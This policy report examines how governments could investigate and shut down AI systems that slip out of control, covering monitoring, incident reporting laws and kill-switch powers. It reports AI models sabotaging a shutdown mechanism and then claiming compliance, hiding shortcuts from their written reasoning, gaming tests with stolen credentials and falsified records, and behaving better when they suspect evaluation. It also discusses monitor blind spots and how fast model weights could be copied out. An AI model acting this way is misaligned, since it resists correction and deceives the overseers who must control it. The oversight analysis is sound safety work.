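People would also have reasons to mislead investigators. A foreign intelligence service could disguise its own operation as a runaway agent, perhaps one running on an American company's model. A company might blame a hacker rather than admit that it had lost control, or blame its software for something an employee ordered. Hugging Face's investigators had to separate real activity from decoys after an intrusion by agents trying to pass a test. A competent government trying to frame someone would presumably leave more convincing decoys.

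### What the system was trying to do

Once investigators know that nobody ordered the attack, they still have to work out the system's goal, which is the central question under H.R. 9917's definition. One action can fit many goals, so investigators need a record of what led up to it.

Most frontier models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text is often the best evidence available, though it is incomplete. The Institute for Security and Technology cites several studies in which models did not disclose all the reasoning behind their answers. Training can make this worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended) to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which would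 have looked like success to anyone reading the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, because the model had partly learned to leave them out of its reasoning.

Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. For an investigator, a confession in the reasoning is therefore stronger evidence than the absence of one. If an agent wrote that it was hiding a file from the monitor and then hid the file, its intent is hard to dispute. If it hid the file and wrote nothing, it may have had an innocent reason or come from a training run like Google's.

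Asking a model afterwards whether it complied is not much help. In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models tasks on a computer that was due to shut down before they had finished. In the first trials, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Some models then claimed to have complied while describing what they had done to prevent the shutdown.

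Experts can disagree even when the facts are fairly clear. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) considers whether OpenAI's agents deceived their developer. The agents had bypassed restrictions and used stolen information to try to pass their developer's test. This may have been deception, or they may simply have used every means they could find to solve the task. The public accounts available in July did not show whether they had tried to hide what they did. The later finding that some agents falsified parts of their own records strengthens the case for deception, though the falsification was aimed mainly at an automatic scorer.

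Records can also disappear. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, explains the European Commission's view that early signs of an incident are often scattered, and that the provider may have lost or overwritten them by the time it learns of the incident. The Commission therefore considers it essential that providers track and document these signs continuously. H.R. 9917 would require a company to preserve its *telemetry*, the automatic record of what a system has been doing, but only after the Secretary had issued an order. By then, the records that could have justified the order may be gone. Congress could fix this simply by requiring companies to keep such records for a fixed period, though businesses that send confidential data to the companies' models would probably object.

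### Running the incident again

Investigators can try to reproduce a suspected loss of control by giving the AI model the same instructions and tools in a simulation, and they can repeat the trial hundreds of times. However, the model may detect that it is in a simulation and behave differently.

In 2025 tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research, summarised by the Institute for Security and Technology, the models' reasoning often referred to the possibility that they were being evaluated. The researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert misbehaviour. A model that had attacked a real company might therefore behave well when officials recreated the conditions, and its developer could present the result as proof that the attack was a freak event.

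A simulation can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The newer models in Anthropic's simulated test misbehaved even though they had identified it as a simulation, and a model that treats a scenario as unreal may show less restraint than it would in real use. Investigators can vary how realistic the simulation looks and observe how the behaviour changes, as Anthropic did. This takes weeks of work by people who know the model well, so the results can inform a decision about restarting a system but would come too late for an emergency shutdown decision.

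### Why most alarms would be false

People cannot read millions of transcripts, so developers use *monitors*, programs that check agents' work and flag anything suspicious. Many monitors are language models. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. Even without such gaps, most of a monitor's flags could be false alarms, because real events are rare.

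Suppose a company runs one million agent sessions a day, and one in ten million involves a real loss of control, which means one real event every ten days. The company's monitor catches 95% of real events and wrongly flags 0.01% of ordinary sessions.

False alarms per day: 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100

Real events caught per day: 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095

Chance that an alarm is real: 0.095 ÷ 100.095 ≈ 0.1%

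An official who shut down the model at the first alarm would almost certainly be making a mistake. The rate of real events used here is invented, but even if they were ten times as common, only about 1% of alarms would be real.

Now suppose a second, equally good check examines every session the first one flags, and its errors are fully independent of the first check's.

False alarms per day: 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01

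Real events caught per day: 0.095 × 0.95 ≈ 0.09

Chance that a double alarm is real: 0.09 ÷ 0.10 ≈ 90%

The company would now get one false alarm every hundred days. But it would miss almost 10% of real events instead of 5%, because an event now counts as detected only if both checks catch it.

The improvement from 0.1% to 90% assumes that the two checks are independent, meaning that when the first wrongly flags a session, the second is no more likely than usual to make the same mistake. Real checks are seldom independent. A security firm's agent that scans its client's network for weaknesses looks like an intruder to almost any monitor, so if the first check wrongly flagged it, the second probably would too. Two monitors may also run on the same model, or read the same reasoning text. If the second check wrongly agreed with 1% of the first one's false alarms, instead of 0.01%, there would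 be one false double alarm a day, and the chance that a double alarm was real would fall to about 8%. If it wrongly agreed with 10% of them, the chance would be below 1%.

The checks may also share blind spots. If a model has learned to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning, every monitor that reads only the reasoning will miss them. Random sampling can miss problems that affect few users. The Institute for Security and Technology cites an experiment in which models learned to manipulate vulnerable users and behave properly with everyone else, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable. A reviewer who read twenty randomly chosen conversations would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

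A second check is more independent of the first if it uses different evidence. A victim's report of a break-in adds much more than a human reviewer's reading of the monitor's summary of a transcript, because a monitor's mistake at one company is unlikely to coincide with a real intrusion at another. The match between the credentials in OpenAI's files and those that Hugging Face had replaced was evidence of this kind.

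The calculation also treats each session separately, but a real event may involve many sessions. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used the same message board, and hundreds of alarms about one unknown message board would be far more convincing than a single alarm. They still wouldn't be conclusive, since a faulty software update could make thousands of agents behave oddly at once.

### Reporting deadlines

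Officials can weigh this evidence only if somebody sends it to them. H.R. 9917 would give companies 15 days to report a covered incident, which is as long as SB 53 allows and much longer than New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Legislature's online listing. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, lists deadlines of two and five days for two kinds of serious incident involving the most advanced general-purpose models in the European Union.

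| Rule | Deadline | Shorter deadline for urgent or graver cases |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9917 (proposed) | 15 days | None |
| SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | 24 hours, on the same condition |
| EU code of practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |

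H.R. 9917 is the only one of these that would lead to emergency shutdowns, yet it has the longest reporting deadline and no shorter one for urgent cases. None of the deadlines would help much during an event that lasts only hours. An agent could start and finish copying itself in one morning, and even a report due within 24 hours might not arrive until the next morning.

The reporting period also starts late. Under H.R. 9917 it starts when the company "becomes aware" of a covered incident, and under SB 53, in AGORA's copy of the text, when the company discovers a critical safety incident. A company that has the evidence but misreads it has arguably not missed the deadline. New York's wording is better because the 72 hours can also start when a developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A developer could not then gain time by delaying its conclusion,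 although it could still argue about what was reasonable.

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July. If all these rules had applied, a report would have been due on 23 July under New York's deadline, 25 July under the European one and 4 August under H.R. 9917. A shorter deadline would have gained nothing in this case, because the agents had left Hugging Face's systems about a week before 23 July and OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

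Reports are more useful for preventing the next event. Anthropic identified its Mythos 5 incident on 24 July, and AISI's followed between 25 and 28 July. A report within 24 hours could have led to a warning on 25 July, and a report within 72 hours could have led to one on 27 July. A report after 15 days would have come on 8 August, after AISI's incident. American officials would also have had to pass any warning to Britain promptly. Arnold and Llerena favour sharing such information with close allies, and they criticise some state laws for restricting what officials can share even within the United States.

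A reporting deadline applies only if the incident is reportable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, Mission Local reported. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the incidents at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either. New York uses the same definition of a critical safety incident, so its faster deadline would probably not have applied. Arnold and Llerena object that these laws require a company to establish that a model deceived it, or showed increased catastrophic risk, before it has to report, even though reports are meant to help establish this. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures,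 even if nobody was hurt. This seems right, because reporting places so little burden on a company.

The reports could contain very little information. California's and New York's forms need only cover the date, the reasons why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena list many other things that officials would want to know, including what safeguards the company had turned off, how hard the incident was to stop and whether any of the harm is continuing. Whether the harm is continuing matters most in an emergency, but neither state's form has to cover it. Members of the public can also report incidents, in California through an online portal that Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes.

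Arnold and Llerena suggest that in urgent cases a company could send a simple notice first and a full report once it has dealt with the problem. They would give companies more time to report most incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, so that engineers can concentrate on repairs. Congress could amend H.R. 9917 to require a notice within an hour or two of any suspected event still in progress, giving only the model, the systems affected and a contact person. Many of these notices would be false alarms, so sending one should not by itself put the company at risk of an order. Under the bill as drafted, the Secretary would have to rely in the first hours on a voluntary call from the developer or a complaint from a victim who may not know whose model it is.

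## What a shutdown order can and cannot stop

Shutting down an agent's model stops the agent from choosing new steps, but whatever it has already started may continue. Switching off Claude Mythos 5 would not have removed its malicious package from the fifteen systems that had installed it, and OpenAI's agents left behind keys and code that another model later used. Anyone who shuts down a model therefore also has to look for what it left behind, which will probably take much longer than the shutdown.

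### Six measures

Possible measures range from closing one customer's account to disconnecting parts of the internet. The times below are rough estimates, measured from when someone with the right access gives the instruction. They exclude detection, which may take days.

| Measure | Who must act | How fast it can work | What else it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account | The developer, or an operator for its own users | Seconds to minutes | Everything else the customer runs through that account |
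| Slow or restrict the model | The developer | Minutes for limits already built in, days for new filters | Heavy and specialised uses |
| Revert to an earlier version | The developer | Minutes to hours, if the old version is ready to run | Products built around the new version |
| Stop inference | The developer and any cloud company that also serves the model | Minutes for a public service, days for scattered internal copies | Every product that relies on the model |
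| Close a data centre | The data centre's operator | Hours for an orderly shutdown, seconds if someone cuts the power | Unrelated customers in the same building |
| Cut network links | Network operators, perhaps in many countries | Minutes for one building, days or never for the whole internet | Anything that needs the connection |

Suspending an account is enough when a single customer's agent has gone wrong. If the fault is in the model, the same failure can happen on any other account. A criminal whose account is suspended can also open another with a stolen card.

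Slowing a model gives people time to watch it. An agent that takes one action a second takes 3,600 an hour. Limited to one a minute, it takes 60, few enough for an engineer to read as they arrive. A developer can also restrict some abilities and keep others, such as by stopping agents from running code while the chatbot keeps answering questions. Chatham House, a London think tank, recommends that developers build in both kill switches and *circuit breakers*, which trip automatically when a model produces certain outputs. A circuit breaker works without an official's order, but it will also trip on false alarms.

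Reverting to an earlier model helps only if that model is safer. Anthropic could have replaced Mythos 5 with Claude Opus 4.7, but Opus 4.7 had deleted a real company's records while being tested.

Most people use "kill switch" to mean stopping inference. Stopping inference is quick for a service that the public uses, because the developer knows which servers handle the requests. Copies that researchers use internally are harder to track down. After disclosing the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI needed more than a week to find and shut down the last version of its research model.

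Closing one data centre may not stop an AI model. Models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, as Vox points out, so the others may take over the work. Closure makes more sense when people can no longer trust the software controls inside the building, for instance because AI agents have gained administrator access to the machines. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, Sobel's amendment, NC12, would require British data centres to install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown order and to hold regular drills. After an incident, they would have to fix the problem and add monitoring before reopening.

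Disconnecting one building from the network is often better than cutting its power, because the machines keep running and investigators can examine them. But disconnection does not stop an AI system from controlling equipment inside the building, such as pumps or cooling.

### When the model runs only on its developer's servers

A shutdown order to the developer works best when no other copy of the system exists to replace the one the developer stops. Most of the systems H.R. 9917 was written for meet this condition.

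The order has to arrive before a copy leaves. Take a model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte. The whole model is then a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, and over a fast connection of 10 gigabits a second it would take this long to copy:

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

No government could investigate an incident and issue an order in the 13 minutes it takes to copy the weights. The developer can slow the copying by limiting how fast data may leave the servers that hold them. At 100 megabits a second, the copy would take about 22 hours, long enough for a security team to notice and stop it. That limit would do more to prevent an escape than any emergency power, but the developer has to set it beforehand.

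### When a copy has left

Once a copy of the model exists outside the developer's control, an order to the developer stops only the original. The developer can still help officials search for the copy by explaining how the model behaves and what traces it leaves.

The model's size makes the search easier. To run at a useful speed, a one-terabyte model has to fit in the memory of its chips. If each chip holds 141 gigabytes, as some common data-centre chips do, the model needs at least eight of them, linked together. Such a machine costs far more than a home computer, and somebody pays for it and its electricity. A cloud company given the right technical details could search for the copy among its customers and shut it down. Compressed versions of the model would need fewer chips and be easier to hide, but they would usually be less capable.

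If the search fails, the copies may multiply. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines the worst case, in which an AI system has spread around the world, or is about to, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. Vermeer looked for measures with global reach that the United States could carry out alone and at short notice, and assessed three.

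The most drastic is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground. The pulse can reach 50,000 volts per metre, which would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna and could ruin the small components connected to it. But a windowless building with metal siding would cut the field to a tenth, and the large computing facilities that would be the main targets may have shielding of this kind. Each explosion would also produce a strong field, above three-quarters of the peak, over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would therefore take:

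150,000,000 × 0.1 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

Other nuclear powers would probably mistake the detonation for a first strike and retaliate with nuclear weapons. The electromagnetic pulse might also wreck the power grids that people needed to keep fighting the AI, while the AI restored itself from backups. Vermeer doubts that the option is viable. He thinks officials who know which machines to target would do better to cut the power to a data centre or a region.

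The second measure is to shut down the internet, and he considers three ways to do it. One uses the system by which networks announce to each other which addresses they can reach. If the largest networks all withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But the US government would need to control almost all of these networks at the same time, and most of them are probably outside the United States.

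Another method is to attack the *domain name system*, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. This is the most practical of the three methods because only twelve organisations run the system's root servers. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many networks keep stored copies of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI system could also bypass the directory by using numerical addresses directly, since people use names mainly because they are easier to remember.

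The last method is to disconnect undersea cables and the exchanges where networks meet. There are more than 600 active or planned cables and over a thousand exchanges. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would keep working. All three methods would stop payments, emergency services and factories from communicating. They would only contain the AI, so people would still have to find the remaining copies without the internet to coordinate the search.

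Vermeer's third measure is to send other software after the AI. What he calls *digital vermin* would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the AI needed. A *hunter/killer AI* would find and delete the AI's copies. It might have a decisive advantage because its owners could give it whole data centres to run on, while its target would have to scavenge for machines. But it would need enough independence to beat a capable opponent while staying under human control, and Vermeer suspects that nobody can build a system that does both. He thinks such software is more likely to work than the other two measures, though nobody has yet shown that it would.

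He concludes that existing tools would probably fail against an AI system that had already spread worldwide, so governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning with other countries. The study is preliminary, and he deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which officials would try first. His imagined system can also survive without human maintainers, which is far beyond anything in the incidents of 2026. Orders to cloud companies could still work against a few copies running on rented machines, if officials found the machines before the copies spread further.

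### When the developer has published the weights

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that no one can recall a model's published weights, and that users can remove its built-in safeguards by *fine-tuning* it, or training it a little further. An order to the developer would end its hosted service and take the weights off its website. Orders to cloud companies and download sites would reach many more users, since most people rent access to large models instead of running them themselves. Anyone who had already downloaded the weights and owned suitable chips could keep running the model.

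This matters more as published models catch up with the best closed ones. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* put published models less than 12 months behind.

If officials shut down a closed model because of what it is *able* to do, they would probably gain less than a year before anybody could download a comparable one. That delay is still worth having, because companies could use it to repair weaknesses in their software. The availability of comparable models matters less when officials shut a model down because of something it is *doing*. Stopping an agent that is attacking a water company protects the company even if similar models exist elsewhere.

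### When the model runs abroad

An American order can stop an American company's model wherever its servers are, because the company must obey American law. Britain is in a weaker position. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that companies headquartered in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law.

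The British government rejected a domestic kill switch in September, arguing that blocking a model at home does little if it runs elsewhere, the BBC reported. The Cabinet Office said that the country "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd's Press Association report, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026). Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026) takes its title from a blunter version of the argument, in which superintelligent systems built in America overwhelm Britain whatever it does at home. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has some sympathy with the decision. He thinks one country's switch would be largely ineffective unless the companies that provide the models and infrastructure cooperated, according to a Slovenian report, Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026).

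Four days before the Cabinet Office's announcement, the AI minister told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) that no country could deal with these risks alone. He said that existing security practices, with thorough monitoring, would "almost certainly" have prevented the summer's incidents. He also announced £115 million for two programmes, one on biological risks and the other to build a government team for responding to incidents with AI agents.

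Supporters of the switch answer that some of the danger would be in Britain. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, wrote in a post on X quoted by Computer Weekly that ministers could use the power if attackers were working from British data centres, or if someone in Britain were building an AI system that could threaten national security by itself. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who proposed a similar power in the House of Lords, wants to be able to stop a runaway system before it compromises critical infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

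The two sides are mostly talking about different cases. If an agent on a server in Virginia attacks a water company in Leeds, closing a data centre in Slough would not stop the attack, and the water company should disconnect the affected equipment. But if the water company uses an agent that has started opening the wrong valves, a British order could disconnect the agent from the company's equipment even though the model runs in Virginia. The same order could stop an attack launched from Slough against France. The government has shown that a domestic power would be incomplete, but that is a weak reason for having none. The MPs' committee accepts the point about foreign developers but still lists the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in British law.

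The stronger objection is that ministers might use the power too rarely to justify the cost of equipping every data centre. That depends on how much of the AI that Britain relies on runs in Britain, and on whether ministers could order an organisation to disconnect from a foreign model as well as order a data centre to close.

### Switching off something people need

A shutdown also affects customers who have done nothing wrong. If a hospital uses a model only to draft letters, its staff will have to write them themselves for a few days. If the model also checks prescriptions and decides which scans a doctor should see first, patients may receive the wrong drug or wait longer. A bank that uses agents to spot fraud would have to choose between letting more fraud through and holding payments until people could check them.

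Cyber defenders are the hardest case, because a shutdown order could help the attacker. Hugging Face used AI to notice and reconstruct the July intrusion. If officials had shut down the model it was using, the company would have lost its best tool during the attack, while a criminal with stolen or published weights would have been unaffected. An order could exempt hospitals and security teams, but the developer would need a verified list of their accounts before the emergency. In June, Anthropic had to suspend all users because it could not tell American users from foreign ones.

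Other companies may not have enough spare capacity to replace a model that is shut down. Suppose three companies supply 40%, 30% and 30% of the AI used by a country's hospitals, and the two smaller ones can each handle 20% more work than they do now. If the largest shuts down, the others can absorb 12 of the missing 40 percentage points, which leaves 70% of the displaced work uncovered. Hospitals would need to reserve capacity in advance, and governments would need to decide who gets priority, as they do when electricity runs short. Staff would also have to test the backup model beforehand, since a prompt that works well on one model may work badly on another.

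Many organisations are not ready to switch suppliers. In a January 2026 House of Lords debate, reproduced by Westminster Brief, a speaker warned that critical industries and sensitive government departments "cannot credibly switch suppliers" because they depend so heavily on American companies. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports a Proton survey in which 74% of respondents worried about losing access to services. Proton has an interest in that worry because it sells European alternatives to American software. So does Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, who told ITPro that reliance on foreign technology already gives other countries a kill switch over British infrastructure. But the worry is reasonable, because in the June suspension an order from Washington cut off users in every country.

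A hospital could instead keep an open-weight model on its own computers, where no foreign company could switch it off. Published weights are a good reserve for the same reason that governments find them hard to control. However, many open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and the United States has reportedly considered restricting their use at home. If it asked its allies to do the same, it could end up controlling both a country's main supply of AI and its fallback, according to a paper described by the University of Surrey.

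For the most important tasks, a backup should work without any AI. A hospital can keep a printed list of patients and their drugs, updated every few hours, and run the wards from it one morning a year. This costs money and annoys people, but it also covers power cuts and ordinary software failures. Jackson (2026) similarly argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy. Officials can also reduce the harm by choosing a milder measure first. If they stop agents from acting but let the model answer questions, a doctor can still ask it about a drug interaction while a nurse places the order by hand.

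### Arrangements between countries

An order that has to work in another country needs that country's help, and diplomats cannot negotiate the terms during an emergency. Chatham House therefore recommends that governments draft agreements in calm conditions and adopt them when a crisis creates the political will. Its model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. American-led negotiators had a full draft years before enough governments were willing to sign, so the final agreement came fairly quickly once they were.

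Such a draft would fix its scope and main obligations in advance. It would come in parts, so that governments could adopt only those that suited the crisis, and it would rely on existing enforcement bodies. For a shutdown, the draft would need to settle at least how much evidence one government must give another, how long the second has to reply, and who pays if the request proves mistaken.

Sharing evidence may be the hardest part of getting another state to shut down an escaped copy of an AI system. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They needed to know who was responsible before they could shape an international response. A government that suspected a foreign state would be very unlikely to send it the technical details needed to find the copy, even if that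 state was innocent and owned the data centre where the copy was running.

Chatham House also proposes emergency back-channels, like the hotline Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis, and joint response teams drawn from the AI safety institutes of allied countries. Allies already share intelligence, so the teams could start soon. But the teams would probably exclude China, which is a major source of open-weight models and has many of the data centres where a copy might run. A hotline would be more useful with China, since it requires much less trust than a joint team.

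The British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed something broader on 30 November. He wants the G20, which includes the United States and China, to agree a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs it in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public good and stays out of the wrong hands. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

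Burnham's plan follows from his government's argument against a domestic switch. If Britain can't protect itself by acting alone, it has to persuade the countries where the models run to act with it. But the announcement includes no procedure for one country to ask another to stop a system. The G20 could begin with a modest promise that every member will name an office to receive such requests at any hour and pass them to the right company. A British official who traced an attack to a server in Virginia would then at least know which office to contact.

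## Powers that exist and powers that are proposed

Governments can already stop some AI systems, but only under laws written for wars, floods, arms sales and faulty products. Most of these laws cover only part of a loss of control. For example, an export law applies if something crosses a border, and a product law applies if the system is on the market. The proposals of 2026 would fill some of the gaps but leave open several questions that the older laws settle.

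### American laws written for other purposes

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends a controlled technology abroad or releases it to a foreign national inside the United States. The department can also tell a single company by letter that a particular transfer now needs a licence. It doesn't have to hold a hearing first, and Congress exempted decisions under the act from most of the usual rules on court review. These powers are therefore at least as fast to use as those in H.R. 9917, and in June they were enough to take two of Anthropic's models offline.

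But the act regulates who receives a technology, not how it behaves. If an American company's AI agent, running on a server in Ohio, damages an American water company, nobody has exported anything. The department could bar foreigners from using the model, but that would stop the agent only if the developer had to cut off everyone else to comply. Even a ban on foreign users would stretch the law somewhat, because the department advised companies for years that letting a foreign customer run software on an American server was generally not an export.

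The Defense Production Act of 1950 is mainly a law for directing production. It lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities as national defence requires, and require companies to put defence contracts first. The act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. A president could therefore try ordering a cloud company to give a defence customer the chips that a runaway model was using. Government lawyers would have to argue that the country needed the chips, although the order's real purpose would be to stop the model. Even then, the developer could move the model to other chips.

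The Defense Production Act's power to collect information is a better fit for a loss of control. President Biden used it in October 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A future president could use the same power to demand records about an incident, which would help the government determine whether an emergency exists but would not stop the system.

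Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can block transactions and freeze property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The act would cover a case in which a foreign intelligence service had stolen a model's weights and was running them on rented servers, but not one in which an American model had gone wrong on its developer's own machines. A president could point to the developer's foreign investors or customers, but the threat would still be domestic. The Supreme Court has shown that it will enforce the act's limits by ruling in February 2026 that the act does not authorise tariffs.

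American police can also ask a judge for a warrant before acting. In 2021, the FBI obtained a court's permission to delete malicious software from hundreds of privately owned computers without first telling their owners. A similar warrant might let agents remove copies of an escaped model from hacked machines. However, the federal rule on remote searches across many districts requires an investigation of a particular computer crime, which a person must have committed knowingly. Investigators would have a suspect if a thief had released the model, but they might have no crime to investigate if the model had copied itself.

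### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, in its current form, comes closest to covering a loss of control. It allows ministers to make emergency regulations when an event, whatever its cause, threatens serious damage to human welfare, including by disrupting supplies of money, food, water or energy, communications, transport or health services. They can act when an emergency "is about to occur", without waiting for the damage. The regulations can prohibit specified activities and authorise the confiscation or destruction of property, which would cover closing a data centre.

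Ministers can use the act only if they need new rules urgently and cannot safely rely on existing law. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or within seven days of being put before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Courts can strike them down for breaching human rights. British ministers did not use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic, when they passed a new act and relied on public health law instead, so it is hard to know how quickly they would use them against an AI system.

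The bigger limitation is that the regulations exist only during an emergency. Ministers could order a data centre to shut down safely within an hour, but they could not have used them a year earlier to make its owner install the equipment and practise the shutdown. This is the best argument for a measure like NC12, which would impose such duties in advance. A minister with last-resort powers under such a measure might also have to explain why those were not enough before making emergency regulations, which are available only where existing law is inadequate.

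The Export Control Act 2002 is much less useful. It lets the British government control exports of goods and transfers of technology, including electronic ones. Ministers could use it to stop a British developer from sending dangerous model weights to a customer abroad. It gives them no power over a model running in Britain for British users, and a licence requirement would do little about a model that had copied itself to another country without permission.

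The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. It can also ask the provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The EU's code of practice counts loss of control as a systemic risk, so the Act covers it without a broad reading of the law.

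Under the act, the Commission "requests" these measures, but a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The procedure is better suited to a model that has looked dangerous for months than to an agent that is attacking a hospital now, because the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting anything and must hear the provider before imposing a fine. The power is also tied to the market, so it would have been of doubtful use against the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had never put on sale.

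China's national emergency plan, revised in early 2025, lists AI safety among the risks that officials should prepare for, alongside more familiar ones such as epidemics and cyberattacks. The plan mainly assigns responsibilities to officials, and the power to give orders comes from other laws. China's Cybersecurity Law, for example, lets the authorities temporarily restrict network communications in a particular region with the approval of the State Council, the country's cabinet. They could use that law if a loss of control threatened public order, though this would cut off a region rather than a particular model. Chinese officials also have much greater informal influence over companies than American or British officials do, so they might not need to cite a statute.

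### An order under H.R. 9917, step by step

H.R. 9917 is more specific than any of these laws about what happens after an official decides to act. The steps below come from the July draft by the U.S. House of Representatives.

The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days from enactment to write rules requiring companies to maintain an off switch. The emergency power does not depend on those rules, so the Secretary could in theory issue an order on the day the bill became law, even to a company that had not yet built an off switch. The department would also publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, but these would not be due until 180 days after enactment.

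An order would first require a finding that a covered incident has occurred. The Secretary would make this finding through the Director of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The draft does not require the two officials to agree or to put their advice in writing, and it sets no minimum time for the consultation, so a telephone call would probably be enough. That is sensible when an attack is under way, but a court might later have no record of what the intelligence agencies thought.

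Under the bill, the Secretary could order any proportionate action, from suspending one account to shutting the system down. Rep. Ted Lieu's office describes the bill as also requiring developers to be able to throttle (slow down) their systems. The draft lists throttling among milder measures that the department must consider when it writes its rules, along with moving customers to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

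When it writes the rules, the department must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill doesn't repeat this requirement for emergency orders, although the disruption would happen under those orders. A Secretary could hardly judge whether an order was proportionate without considering hospitals and power companies, but the bill would be clearer if it stated the requirement for orders too.

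The company must then, "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and telemetry, tell operators and users as far as it can about the order and how it may affect them, and confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order. The draft sets no deadline in hours for these steps, so the order itself would have to set one.

Once the company confirms, the department must check by audit, telemetry, site inspection or another forensic method. This is useful because stray copies of a model can be hard to find, as OpenAI discovered in July. But the system would be very complicated, and CISA might need engineers from the company or one of its rivals to tell it whether the model had really stopped. The Secretary must also report to Congress on the finding, the actions ordered and the company concerned. The draft sets no deadline for the report, while NC12 would give a British minister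 seven days.

The company has until 9 a.m. on Wednesday 9 June to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force while it waits. If it files at the last moment, the Secretary has until Monday 14 June to decide, and if the Secretary doesn't respond by then, the draft treats the silence as a refusal. A company could therefore lose a week's business and receive no reasons. For a company that only just met the revenue condition, the week would cost about:

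$500 million × 7 ÷ 365 ≈ $9.6 million

The company may also petition the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit to review the order, within 60 days of the order (by Friday 6 August in this example). The court has no deadline for ruling. The draft does not appear to require the company to wait for the Secretary's answer first, so its lawyers could file on the first afternoon and ask the court to suspend the order until it rules. The draft rules out automatic suspension only for the petition to the Secretary, and federal appeals courts can ordinarily suspend an agency's order while they review it.

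American aviation law uses the same three time periods as H.R. 9917. When the Federal Aviation Administration revokes a pilot's or an airline's certificate by emergency order, the holder has 48 hours to challenge the claim that there is an emergency, and must receive an answer within five days. But that answer comes from a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, which can suspend the order. The Board has 60 days to decide the whole appeal, whereas H.R. 9917 gives the company 60 days to start one. Congress could adopt the aviation procedure without delaying the original order.

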